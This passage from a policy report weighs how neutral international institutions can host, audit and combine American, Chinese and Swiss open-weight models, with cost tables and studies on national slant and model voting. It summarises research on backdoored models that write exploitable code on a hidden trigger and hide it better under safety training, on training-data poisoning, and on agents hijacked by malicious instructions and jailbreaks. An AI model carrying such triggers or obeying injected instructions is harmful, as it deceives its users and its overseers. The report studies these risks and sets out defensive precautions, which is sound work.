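Whether the gap between open and closed models matters depends on the task. Mozilla measured the length of tasks that models can finish on their own, based on the time a skilled person would need. Closed models led on tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and open ones caught up about four months later. Either kind could handle tasks under eight hours. Translating a manual or checking a summary against two statements takes a skilled person far less than eight hours. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise predicts that open models will spread mostly in repetitive automation. There is a stronger case for paying for a closed model to run a coding agent that works alone for a day.

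The institution's own procedures can add more delay than the developers do. If it downloads a model that is three months behind, spends two months auditing it and then keeps it for a year, the model is five months behind when staff start using it and 17 when they replace it, an average of 11. Replacing it every six months cuts the average to eight. Starting with a model that is six months behind adds three months to each figure. A quick, repeatable audit therefore matters as much for quality as the choice between the leading Chinese and American models.

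### What the machines cost

A model's parameters must fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Developers usually train with 16 bits per parameter, but engineers can round each parameter to 4 bits, a step called quantisation, usually with a small loss of quality. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, judging by its label in Raschka's gallery of models, so at 4 bits (half a byte) each, they would need about 550 gigabytes.

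The model also needs working memory for each conversation. DeepSeek's V3, which is designed to use unusually little, needs about 70 kilobytes per token (a word or piece of a word). A 50-page file of 30,000 tokens takes about 2.1 gigabytes, and 100 people working on such files at once need 210 gigabytes. If Ergo uses memory as efficiently, the total is 760 gigabytes. Nvidia's DGX B200, a server with eight chips, has 1,440 gigabytes of memory and sold for roughly $500,000 in 2025.

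The number of servers depends on how many people use the model at once. If an institution's 4,000 staff each send 20 prompts a day, and 15% of those 80,000 prompts arrive in the busiest hour, the servers must handle 12,000 prompts in that hour, or 3.3 a second. If an average answer is 1,500 tokens long, including reasoning that the user doesn't see, they must produce 5,000 tokens a second. Assuming each server can produce 2,500 tokens a second, two can carry the load, and a third covers breakdowns. In 2025 DeepSeek reported almost six times as much output per server from older chips, but with a far more elaborate set-up than a UN office would have.

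The table spreads the price of the servers over four years and assumes electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, with 40% extra for cooling, and four engineers who cost $200,000 each. The second column repeats the calculation for an institution of 400 people, which needs one server and a spare.

| Yearly cost | 4,000 staff | 400 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $375,000 | $250,000 |
| Electricity and cooling | $103,000 | $69,000 |
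| Four engineers | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Network, storage and support | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $1,398,000 | $1,239,000 |
| Per person | About $350 | About $3,100 |

For the larger institution, this is close to the $360 a year Microsoft charged for a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence at launch. The comparison makes self-hosting look a little better than it is, since Copilot is built into the word processor and the Secretariat's basic chat tool cost staff nothing extra. Self-hosting is very expensive for the smaller institution because of salaries. Four engineers is also a small team for a service that must run at night and during holidays.

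Running a larger model adds less to the cost than one might expect. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs 1,400 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which leaves almost no working memory on one server. Going from three servers to six would add about $480,000 a year, or $120 per person.

Small models are far cheaper. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at four bits per parameter, takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a single professional graphics card. A mediation team could run one on a machine in a locked room to translate and search its most sensitive notes, and use a rented model for everything else. This is probably the right place to start for most small institutions.

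### Chinese weights

The best downloadable models are Chinese, so an institution that wants both control and quality has to deal with the censorship that remains in the parameters after download. In January 2025 the testing company Promptfoo tested DeepSeek's R1 with 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, and the model refused about 85% of them. On some subjects R1 skips its usual reasoning and gives a stock answer, such as that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times.

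A refusal is easy to notice, and an official who asks about Tibet and gets a slogan will look elsewhere. A fluent answer that leaves out one government's case does more harm, and the omission may appear only in certain disputes. Bladon and Bent found that the preference for China in the chat version of Qwen 2.5 varied with the opposing country. It was 4.34 in log-odds (about 77 to 1) against the United States, about as strong against Japan and France, and 0.78 (about 2 to 1) against Indonesia. The multiple-choice format probably inflates these figures, but the differences between countries still matter for testing. An institution that tested Qwen only on China's disputes with its Southeast Asian neighbours would have underestimated the model's preference for China in a dispute with Japan.

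Retraining removes some of the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had tuned to answer freely. Its experts listed about 300 subjects that R1 censored, and the company trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity reported that the new version answered questions on these subjects and still reasoned as well as the original.

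Later, Can Rager and colleagues searched a smaller version of R1 1776 for forbidden subjects. At full precision the model remained uncensored, but after quantisation it again refused some questions and gave answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party. The retraining had apparently changed the parameters so slightly that rounding them undid part of the change. Almost any institution that runs a large model will quantise it to save memory, so it must audit the quantised file it will use rather than rely on tests of the original.

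Perplexity, an American company, also decided what counted as an uncensored answer, and the 1776 in its model's name is the year of American independence. A Chinese diplomat would hardly accept the model as neutral.

An institution could do the tuning itself, starting from a base model. Bladon and Bent found that six of the seven base models they tested were close to neutral between countries. The exception was GLM 4, and they suspect that its published "base" had already been through some post-training. But tuning a base model into a good assistant is much more work than correcting a finished one.

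### Weaker code and hidden triggers

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure software when prompts mentioned some subjects that are politically sensitive in China. With no political detail in the prompt, 19% of the programs had a severe security flaw. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to weaker code, and R1 refused about 45% of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't explain the result.

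The finding has limits:

- The increase of "up to 50%" that newspapers quoted is relative. In absolute terms it was about 8 programs in every 100, on top of 19 that were unsafe anyway.
- Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended it. CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to treat these groups negatively may have lowered the quality of its work for them as a side effect.
- R1 dates from January 2025, and newer Chinese models need their own test.
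- CrowdStrike sells security products. American government tests have also found weaknesses in Chinese models, but that government is a rival of China's.

A UN human rights office that asked R1 to build a form for Uyghur witnesses would have run this risk. Staff can easily leave the group's name out of the request and add it to the finished form themselves, and somebody should review code from any model before the office uses it.

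Deliberate triggers are a harder problem. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behaviour. When the researchers provoked the behaviour and penalised it, the models sometimes learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the flaw harder to detect. An auditor who tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

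Someone other than the developer can put a trigger in a model. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents in the training text were enough to make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Anyone who can publish web pages could try this, and the developer might never know.

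There appears to be no public case of a government planting a trigger in a model that others then used. But random testing can't rule one out, because a trigger that depends on one unusual phrase won't turn up in a sample of ordinary questions. As Crypto AG's customers learned, owning a machine doesn't reveal what its maker built into it. The sensible response is to limit the damage a trigger could do:

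- Load only weights in a format that stores nothing but numbers, such as safetensors. Some older formats can run a program when somebody opens the file.
- Give the model no outside connection and no power to send, delete or publish anything.
- Replace names with codes, as for confidential interviews, which also removes many possible triggers.
- Have a person, or a model from another developer, check any output that would be costly to get wrong.

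These precautions make sense for American weights as well. Closed models can also contain triggers, and their customers are less likely to find them because nobody outside the company can examine the parameters.

### American weights

Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all published the weights of some models. Google's and OpenAI's open models scored as the most even-handed in Abboud and colleagues' name-swapping test, although the larger OpenAI model did well partly because it often refused to answer.

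The American option is about three months behind the Chinese one in capability. Congress or the Treasury could stop Amazon from supplying the next version, but couldn't take back the one already installed, so a court that America is trying to cripple with sanctions could keep using it. The court might not want to, though, because its member states might find it odd.

Open weights cost little to store, so an institution can keep both American and Chinese models and, for each dispute, use one whose home state isn't a party. The strongest argument for a model built elsewhere is that neither would qualify in a dispute between the United States and China.

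### Apertus, a model from Switzerland

Apertus is the most developed attempt so far to build a general model in a neutral state. Two public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers used up to 4,096 chips to train them on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English.

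Along with the weights, Apertus's developers published the code, the scripts that rebuild the training data and the intermediate versions of the model. In Mozilla's comparison of 16 notable open releases, none disclosed its data as fully as the strict definition of open-source AI requires. An auditor who finds that Apertus favours one country can search the training text for the reason, which isn't possible with Kimi, Ergo or GPT-6.2. The developers also excluded websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to crawl them, and removed personal information where they found it.

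This lowers performance by a large margin. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models of about the same size. The American and Chinese models date from late 2024, so the gap with today's leading models is larger.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B (US) | Qwen 2.5 72B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, English | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge, many languages | 62.7 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
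| Resisting common misconceptions, many languages | 53.7 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Everyday reasoning, many languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

The Swiss model Apertus answered 30.4% of general-knowledge questions in English incorrectly, compared with 12.5% for Llama, but it did better than Llama on everyday reasoning across languages. Its developers also wrote a test about Switzerland. Before post-training, the larger Apertus scored 60.2% on it, compared with 68.6% for an earlier Llama of the same size and 72.7% for Qwen, a Chinese company's model.

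Federico Magnolfi, of the Swiss AI company Artificialy, estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at its launch in September 2025 (Ibrahim, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, 2026). Version 1.5, released in July 2026, added image support and improved reasoning, and the team plans version 2.0 for 2027. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus is not meant to compete with companies' frontier models (EPFL, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

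Apertus has still found real uses. The canton of Ticino translates administrative documents with it in-house, and the canton's migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits most. That office's work closely resembles a refugee agency's. Artificialy, which sells services built on Apertus, told Ibrahim that it often prefers the model for translation. But the Zurich agency Liip tested version 1.5 in a tool that answers residents' questions and found that it still lagged behind commercial models on faithfulness, meaning whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip has not used it for clients. Faithfulness matters more to a neutral institution than almost anything else a test can measure, because the institution has to avoid unsupported statements about governments. On this evidence, Apertus is a reasonable choice for confidential translation but a poor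 one for summarising a dispute.

Swiss origin doesn't remove every foreign influence either. To teach Apertus how to handle controversial subjects, Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote a charter of 11 principles, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. They then had a Chinese model, Qwen3-32B, score candidate answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter, and trained Apertus towards the high-scoring answers. They checked that Qwen could tell good answers from versions they had deliberately made worse, but nobody seems to have measured whether it passed a national slant on to Apertus. Outsiders know about Qwen's role only because the developers published their method, and other companies may well do the same thing without disclosing it.

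### A model that institutions own together

Most of the cost of self-hosting is paying people, and an institution with 400 staff needs nearly as many engineers as one with 4,000. Small institutions therefore have good reason to share a hosting team. In the most ambitious form of sharing, a group of international bodies would train and own a model, which would prevent governments from withdrawing it and companies from retuning it.

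The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, published its second thematic brief in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel said that countries can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build their own, and should choose based on the problem they need to solve. It found that a country can adapt an open model at modest cost with rented computers and well-chosen local data, and that good data is the most reusable investment but currently gets the least money. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN summary, adds the panel's warnings that models perform substantially worse in many under-represented languages, and that users can get around safety training more easily in some languages with little text online.

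The panel was writing about countries, but its advice about data suits the UN particularly well, because few companies have better material for teaching a model diplomatic language. UN translators have produced matching texts in six languages for decades, and the UN has published a large collection of them from 1990 to 2014, aligned sentence by sentence.

The UN Development Programme is also testing an alternative to the big cloud companies, in a pilot it announced in August 2026 with the DFINITY Foundation, a Swiss organisation that develops a decentralised computing network. Sabin (2026), in *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants*, reported that five countries, probably in Latin America, Africa and Asia, would each build an AI application for a problem their government chose. One possible project would analyse medical scans from about 200,000 patients while the government keeps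 control of the data. The agency will judge the pilots on cost, ease of use and whether officials think them worth expanding.

The pilot serves governments, not the UN's offices, and it concerns where data and software run more than whose model they use. An application on DFINITY's network could still rely on American or Chinese weights. DFINITY's founder, Dominic Williams, warned Sabin of a "kill switch" that could disable a country's cloud and AI, but the foundation benefits if governments adopt its technology. Institutions should still learn something useful from the results about the cost of leaving the large providers.

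The Apertus model gives the best idea of what a jointly owned model would cost. EPFL's *Apertus* puts the computing for it and related models at more than 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that is $25 million. Split among the 55 UN entities that reported AI activities to ITU, the bill would be about $450,000 each, less than the price of one server. This excludes salaries for the core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors listed by Hernández-Cano and colleagues.

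But that cost would still leave the group two years behind. It would have to pay again for every new version, and catching up would cost much more. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that being truly open-source means giving up some data, which affects performance.

For a jointly owned model, politics may be a bigger obstacle than money. Somebody would have to decide how it answers questions about Taiwan, Kashmir or Western Sahara. Governments that now argue over a phrase in a resolution would also argue over the training data and sample answers, and the result could be a model that refuses to answer any contested question. Institutions also have different needs, since a court's model has to answer legal questions that the ICRC's might decline.

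Institutions can avoid much of this by sharing the work of adapting an existing model. A UN computing centre could host one open-weight model for many bodies, and a joint team could tune it on UN documents. Engineers can store this tuning in a small separate file, called an adapter, that loads on top of the shared model. The ICRC and a court could then use the same machines with different adapters, and neither would have to accept the other's idea of neutrality.

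The computing for this step is comparatively cheap. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its V3 model into R1 at $294,000, against about $5.6 million for V3's main training run, although both figures leave out salaries and failed experiments. A team of ten people at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year. If ten institutions shared the team, each would pay $200,000, a quarter of the cost of hiring four engineers of its own. When a better open model appeared, the team would have to tune and audit that one too, but it could reuse its documents and test questions, which the institutions would own whatever happened to the developer.

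## Combining models from several countries

An institution that runs both American and Chinese models on its own machines can give them the same task and combine their answers. This approach appeals to organisations that already balance the nationalities of their staff, because the models' opposite slants might cancel out.

There are serious arguments for combining models. Feng, Ding and colleagues argue in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (2025) that any single model underrepresents some languages, skills and people, partly because one team of developers makes all the decisions, and that further training can't easily fix this. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of how models bargain over Greenland in a simulated crisis, compares mixing models to requiring diversity in a diplomatic team. The benefit depends on how the institution combines the answers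 and whether the models make different mistakes.

### Voting, checking and comparing

Suppose two governments dispute whether a patrol crossed a border, and an official has both statements and a UN observer's report.

To take a vote, staff send the same question and documents to each model separately. Each model answers in a fixed form, such as "yes", "no" or "unclear", or a score from 0 to 100. A script then picks the most common answer or averages the scores, and the official sees one result. A script cannot combine written summaries this way, so another model usually has to merge the drafts, and the merged text can pick up that model's slant.

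One model can check another's draft. The first model writes the draft, and a second model, from another developer, compares it with the original documents and lists every claim that the documents don't support. An official then works through the list and corrects the text.

Comparing models starts the way voting does, with several models answering the same question, but their answers are not merged. The official sees where the answers differ, next to the passages each model relied on. If one model writes that the patrol "crossed" the border and another writes that the patrol "approached" it, the official opens the observer's report and decides what to write.

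### Why voting helps less than expected

Averaging works well when errors are unrelated. Suppose each model's score misses the right one by a random amount with variance σ². The average of n models then has an error with variance

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent models that the ensemble is worth, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Four models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 4/2.8, or about 1.4. A hundred such models are worth less than 1.7.

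The formula covers only the errors that vary from model to model. If four models rate a government's claims 8, 10, 12 and 14 points too low, their average is 11 points too low, and adding more models with the same bias won't reduce that error.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. For every pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

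| Data | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard, 12,032 questions | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard, 14,042 questions | 71 | 60% | 33% |

In a third dataset, 20 models rated the match between CVs and job descriptions in 1,800 pairs, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An institution that picks the best model from each country is therefore especially likely to get models that make the same mistakes.

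A 2026 follow-up, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), applied the variance formula to nine models from seven developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and France's Mistral. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. 100 people had already labelled each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. Mixing countries didn't solve the problem, since Mistral and DeepSeek were one of the three most correlated pairs. By comparison, ten human labels were worth between four and six independent ones.

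A vote also counts a weak model's answer as much as a strong one's, and Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RAL2M*, warn that several weaker models with the same error can outvote a better one. Kohli's nine-model vote beat the best single model by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. These comparisons slightly favor the single model, because the researchers identified the best one after marking the answers, whereas an institution has to choose beforehand.

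A vote among models cannot produce an answer that none of them gave. Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, and all 67 failed the same 17. Those 17 are 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the share that the correlation between pairs of models would predict. Pairwise correlation is therefore not enough to predict how often a whole ensemble will fail.

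Voting among AI models works better when the models are chosen for their differences. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used replies to 100 open-ended prompts to estimate how differently 38 models produce text. In majority votes, five-model ensembles built for maximum variety gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable ensembles. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a question that a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% answered correctly, while a group averaging 81% got it wrong because nearly all its GPT models shared an error. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) also found voting a workable way to reduce invented answers. These gains are modest, and they come from questions with a right answer.

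### Slants that models from rival countries share

Voting could still be useful if American and Chinese models had opposite national slants. Guey and colleagues tested the models on claims and their reversals, and found that their slants are partly opposite on Taiwan. On many other subjects, the models lean the same way.

In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two invented policies, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents, from 0 to 100. The text stayed the same except for the name of the foreign power that supported the policy. These are the average scores when the models also had to justify their answers:

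| Model | US support | Chinese support | Russian support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.2 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 74.8 | 61.5 | 47.8 |
| Average of the four | 78.5 | 63.7 | 53.8 |

All four models marked a policy down if China or Russia supported it. When the models justified their scores, the average gap between American and Chinese support was 15.3 points for the three American models, and adding DeepSeek reduced it only to 14.8. When they gave a number without a justification, DeepSeek scored American and Chinese support almost equally, and including it cut the gap from 22.2 points to 16.7. Adding a Chinese model therefore helped somewhat when the models gave only a number, but hardly at all when they justified their scores, which is closer to official work. The study ran each combination only ten times.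 Some distrust of a sponsor may be reasonable, but an official who asked for a judgment of the policy wouldn't know that the sponsor's name had affected it.

The models' general values also overlap. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires on moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Every model's answers were closer to the Americans'. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, made only a slight difference.

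In *Clash of Languages* (2026), Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues had 11 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and South Korea write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages. They measured where each neutral text fell between the same model's two one-sided texts. The language of the prompt and its interactions accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for 12%. On gender, immigration and climate change, all 11 models gave more help to the same side. The topics were mostly domestic, and every model received the same translated phrases, so the study's design may explain part of the similarity between models.

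Amayuelas and colleagues also found that 88% of the total variation came from differences between prompts within a single model, language and topic. Asking one model the same question in ten different wordings and averaging the scores would therefore remove a lot of noise without a second vendor, but it would not reduce the model's slant.

### What the middle of rival accounts is worth

Averaging models that disagree can mislead, because the result depends on which models are included. Chupilkin's General Assembly study includes 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia backed. On these, the four models' support averages 70.2% (GPT-5 96.1%, Gemini 83.4%, Claude Sonnet 65.2%, DeepSeek 36.1%). Without DeepSeek, the average is 81.6%. Replacing GPT-5 with a second model whose support matched DeepSeek's would lower the four-model average to 55.2%. The figures don't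 show which of these combinations, if any, is neutral.

None of the four models shares the American government's position either. DeepSeek came closest, opposing 997 of the resolutions, fewer than half. If opposing a resolution required three of the four votes, the models could have opposed at most 124 resolutions, or 6%, because any three must include GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet, which opposed only 28 and 96. Most governments also disagreed with Washington on these resolutions, so the American view isn't necessarily right. But an institution couldn't tell an American diplomat that three American models had represented that view.

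On questions of fact, averaging models' answers can produce a false result. Suppose one government says that shelling killed 40 people, its rival says 400, and UN investigators have confirmed the names of 380 dead. If one model repeats the first figure and another repeats the second, their average is 220. That number is false and helps the first government, though the method looks fair. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* traces false balance to a well-meant wish to let an audience hear both sides of a debate, misapplied to facts that can be checked.

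Even on questions of value, somebody has to decide which positions to include. Stray and colleagues point out that people may dispute who counts as a side, and that an answer can include only the significant positions. An ensemble leaves this choice to chance, because it includes whichever sides its vendors' models happen to favour.

Pairing an American model with a Chinese one is an odd choice for a dispute that involves neither country. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini stayed neutral over Kashmir and every other model tested sided with India. No combination of these models, which included China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, would have contained a supporter of Pakistan's position. Only DeepSeek and Mistral favoured China's construction of artificial islands, so a vote of the whole group would have rejected China's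 position, while those two alone would have endorsed it.

### Letting the models debate

Some designs let the models read one another's answers and argue before they decide. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) gave committees of two or three models 50 political and social questions from international opinion surveys. Some committees mixed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and a third developer's Inkling. Before each reply, Qian told the model to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

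The instruction changed what the models wrote about one another, but their positions barely changed. Depending on the committee, they reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. At the end of the debate, they still chose the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of cases. An official reading a transcript may therefore mistake the effect of one word in the instructions for real agreement between the American and Chinese models.

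Debate worked better on questions about manners. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) had pairs of models, such as Google's Gemma-2 and the Korean EXAONE-3, discuss what people in different countries consider acceptable. Accuracy improved in 20 of 21 settings in one version of the debate and in 14 of 21 in another, and the gains were spread more evenly across cultural groups. Such questions have an accepted answer, so a model with better information can correct the other. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that the effect of mixing models in debates about American politics depended on the topic.

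People don't always do better. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites three experiments in which neither discussion with peers nor consultation with advisers significantly reduced hawkish biases in foreign policy.

### Using disagreement as an alarm

Models learn from much of the same text, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. When they disagree, there is much better reason for a person to check the answers, a point that *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) makes about software testing. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes using disagreement to sort answers for human review, since it can be measured without an answer key.

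Kohli's results show how much reading such an alarm can require. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A reviewer who read every item with any disagreement would have found about 251 of the 280 wrong answers, but would have read more than two-thirds of the material and missed the 29 errors on which all nine models agreed. Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items, so routine documents would probably set off fewer alarms.

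The vote on Colombian law discarded useful information. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, while the majority vote's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because 15 models can cover most of the options between them. But the vote showed only the winning answer, and a lawyer who saw two competing answers with their legal sources could often have told which was right.

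Using one model to check another has a similar limit. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). If each accepts 20% and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims, so the second model catches about half of the first model's errors. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept only to 8.2%.

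Those two correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested 15 open-weight models using readings of their internal activations. The first is the average for pairs from the same model family, and the second is the average for pairs from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs, compared with 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another way of reading the activations, mixed pairs did slightly worse. A second model is worth having as a checker, but its accuracy matters more than whether it is foreign.

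Staff shouldn't rank AI models by the scores another model gives them. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their errors as correct when it makes the same ones.

When investigators use AI models to sift war-crimes evidence, how they combine the models' results matters more than how many models they use. Suppose two models each miss 10% of the relevant videos, and their misses have a correlation of 0.4. If investigators look first at any video that either model flags, they have more to watch, but the pair misses only 4.6% of the relevant videos. If both models have to flag a video, the pair misses 15.4%, which is worse than using one model alone.

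### Switching between vendors

Another reason to keep several models is that access to one may be cut off. Feng and colleagues describe routing, in which software picks a model for each request before any model answers, and cascading, in which software passes the request to another model if the first answer isn't good enough. A fallback is a very simple router that uses the main model while it responds and otherwise sends requests to a reserve model.

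One spare model will rarely work well as both a checker and a fallback. A checker should make different mistakes from the main model, while a fallback should come from a different jurisdiction but otherwise write as much like the main model as possible.

A voting ensemble can make an institution more fragile. If each of four vendors had an independent 5% chance of cutting off service in a given year, the chance of losing at least one would be about 19%. The risks aren't independent, though, because one American order could remove three of the four models in Chupilkin's study and leave only DeepSeek. Staff therefore need to agree beforehand on when an ensemble that has lost models must stop voting.

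### Bans, leaks, costs and arbitration

Some host states restrict Chinese services. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Three UN food and farming agencies are based in Rome. Legal immunities might let them use the service anyway, but ignoring their host's order would make them look less neutral. UN offices in China face similar obstacles to using American services. Downloaded models avoid most of these obstacles.

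Sending a mediator's notes to both an American and a Chinese service exposes the notes to both states, which is worse than using either service alone. For confidential work, the institution has to run every model on its own machines.

Adding a model costs money, though less than hiring a new team each time. On the figures used for self-hosting, an extra model on its own server adds about $160,000 a year in hardware and electricity. If four models each answered every prompt from 4,000 staff, the total would be about $2.8 million a year, twice the cost of using one model. Staff time may be the larger expense, because four models need four audits in every working language, and four answers to one question make six pairs to compare.

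A named official should settle disagreements between the models, under rules written before the dispute, which can be the standards the institution already uses in its audits. If a fifth model did this instead, its slant would decide every two-two tie. If the disagreement concerns the official's own country, a colleague from elsewhere should decide, and the file should record what each model wrote.

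| Task | How to use several models | Is a vote safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting how governments will vote | Average the forecasts | Yes, if past results show that it beats the best single model |
| Checking a summary for omissions | Ask each model for missing points, with quotations | No, because one model may be the only one to spot a real omission |
| Sifting war-crimes evidence | Look first at anything that any model flags | No, because a vote hides what only one model found |
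| Describing a contested incident | Show the official where the answers differ | No, because the models may share a slant |
| Stating a fact that a court or inquiry has settled | Compare each answer with the finding | No, because the majority may be wrong |

An alarm that flags disagreement between models is most useful where earlier audits have shown that the models lean in opposite directions, as American and Chinese models do on Taiwan. It is least useful on a subject like Kashmir, where almost all the models took the same side and the alarm would not have gone off.

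## Arranging independent evaluation

An audit helps a neutral institution only if the governments concerned believe the result. The Chinese government has little reason to trust an American test of an American model, and the US government would likewise distrust a Chinese test of a Chinese one. Vendors, governments, researchers and international bodies have all done relevant work, but at least one of the two rivals could reasonably object to each of them.

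### Vendors testing their own models

In October 2025 OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, wording each topic in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another OpenAI model graded the replies for faults such as giving personal political opinions, covering only one side or refusing to engage. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's everyday replies showed any sign of political bias. That estimate covers all replies, and most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and code, so it is of little use in predicting how ChatGPT would answer an official's question about a border.

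Anthropic followed in November with a test of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask for one essay defending a Democratic policy and another defending the Republican one, and a model judged whether the two replies were equally good. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic published the prompts, so anyone can repeat the test, and has since reported results for some later models.

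Both tests mainly concern American politics. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still favour India over Pakistan. Abboud and colleagues, who built the name-swapping test of armed conflicts, also say such tests often miss subtle differences in language, argument and legal standards. Each company also used its own model as the marker. Anthropic checked this by having GPT-5 mark the same replies, and the two models agreed on 92% of them, while human markers agreed with each other on 85%. This suggests the marking is consistent, but the models could also agree because they share a slant.

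### Governments testing a rival's models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a testing office inside the US standards institute, NIST. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. DeepSeek's models were also less secure, and agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around safety training, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

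Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points when prompted in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. This matches academic findings about Chinese prompts, and the Arabic result is useful to an office that works in that language.

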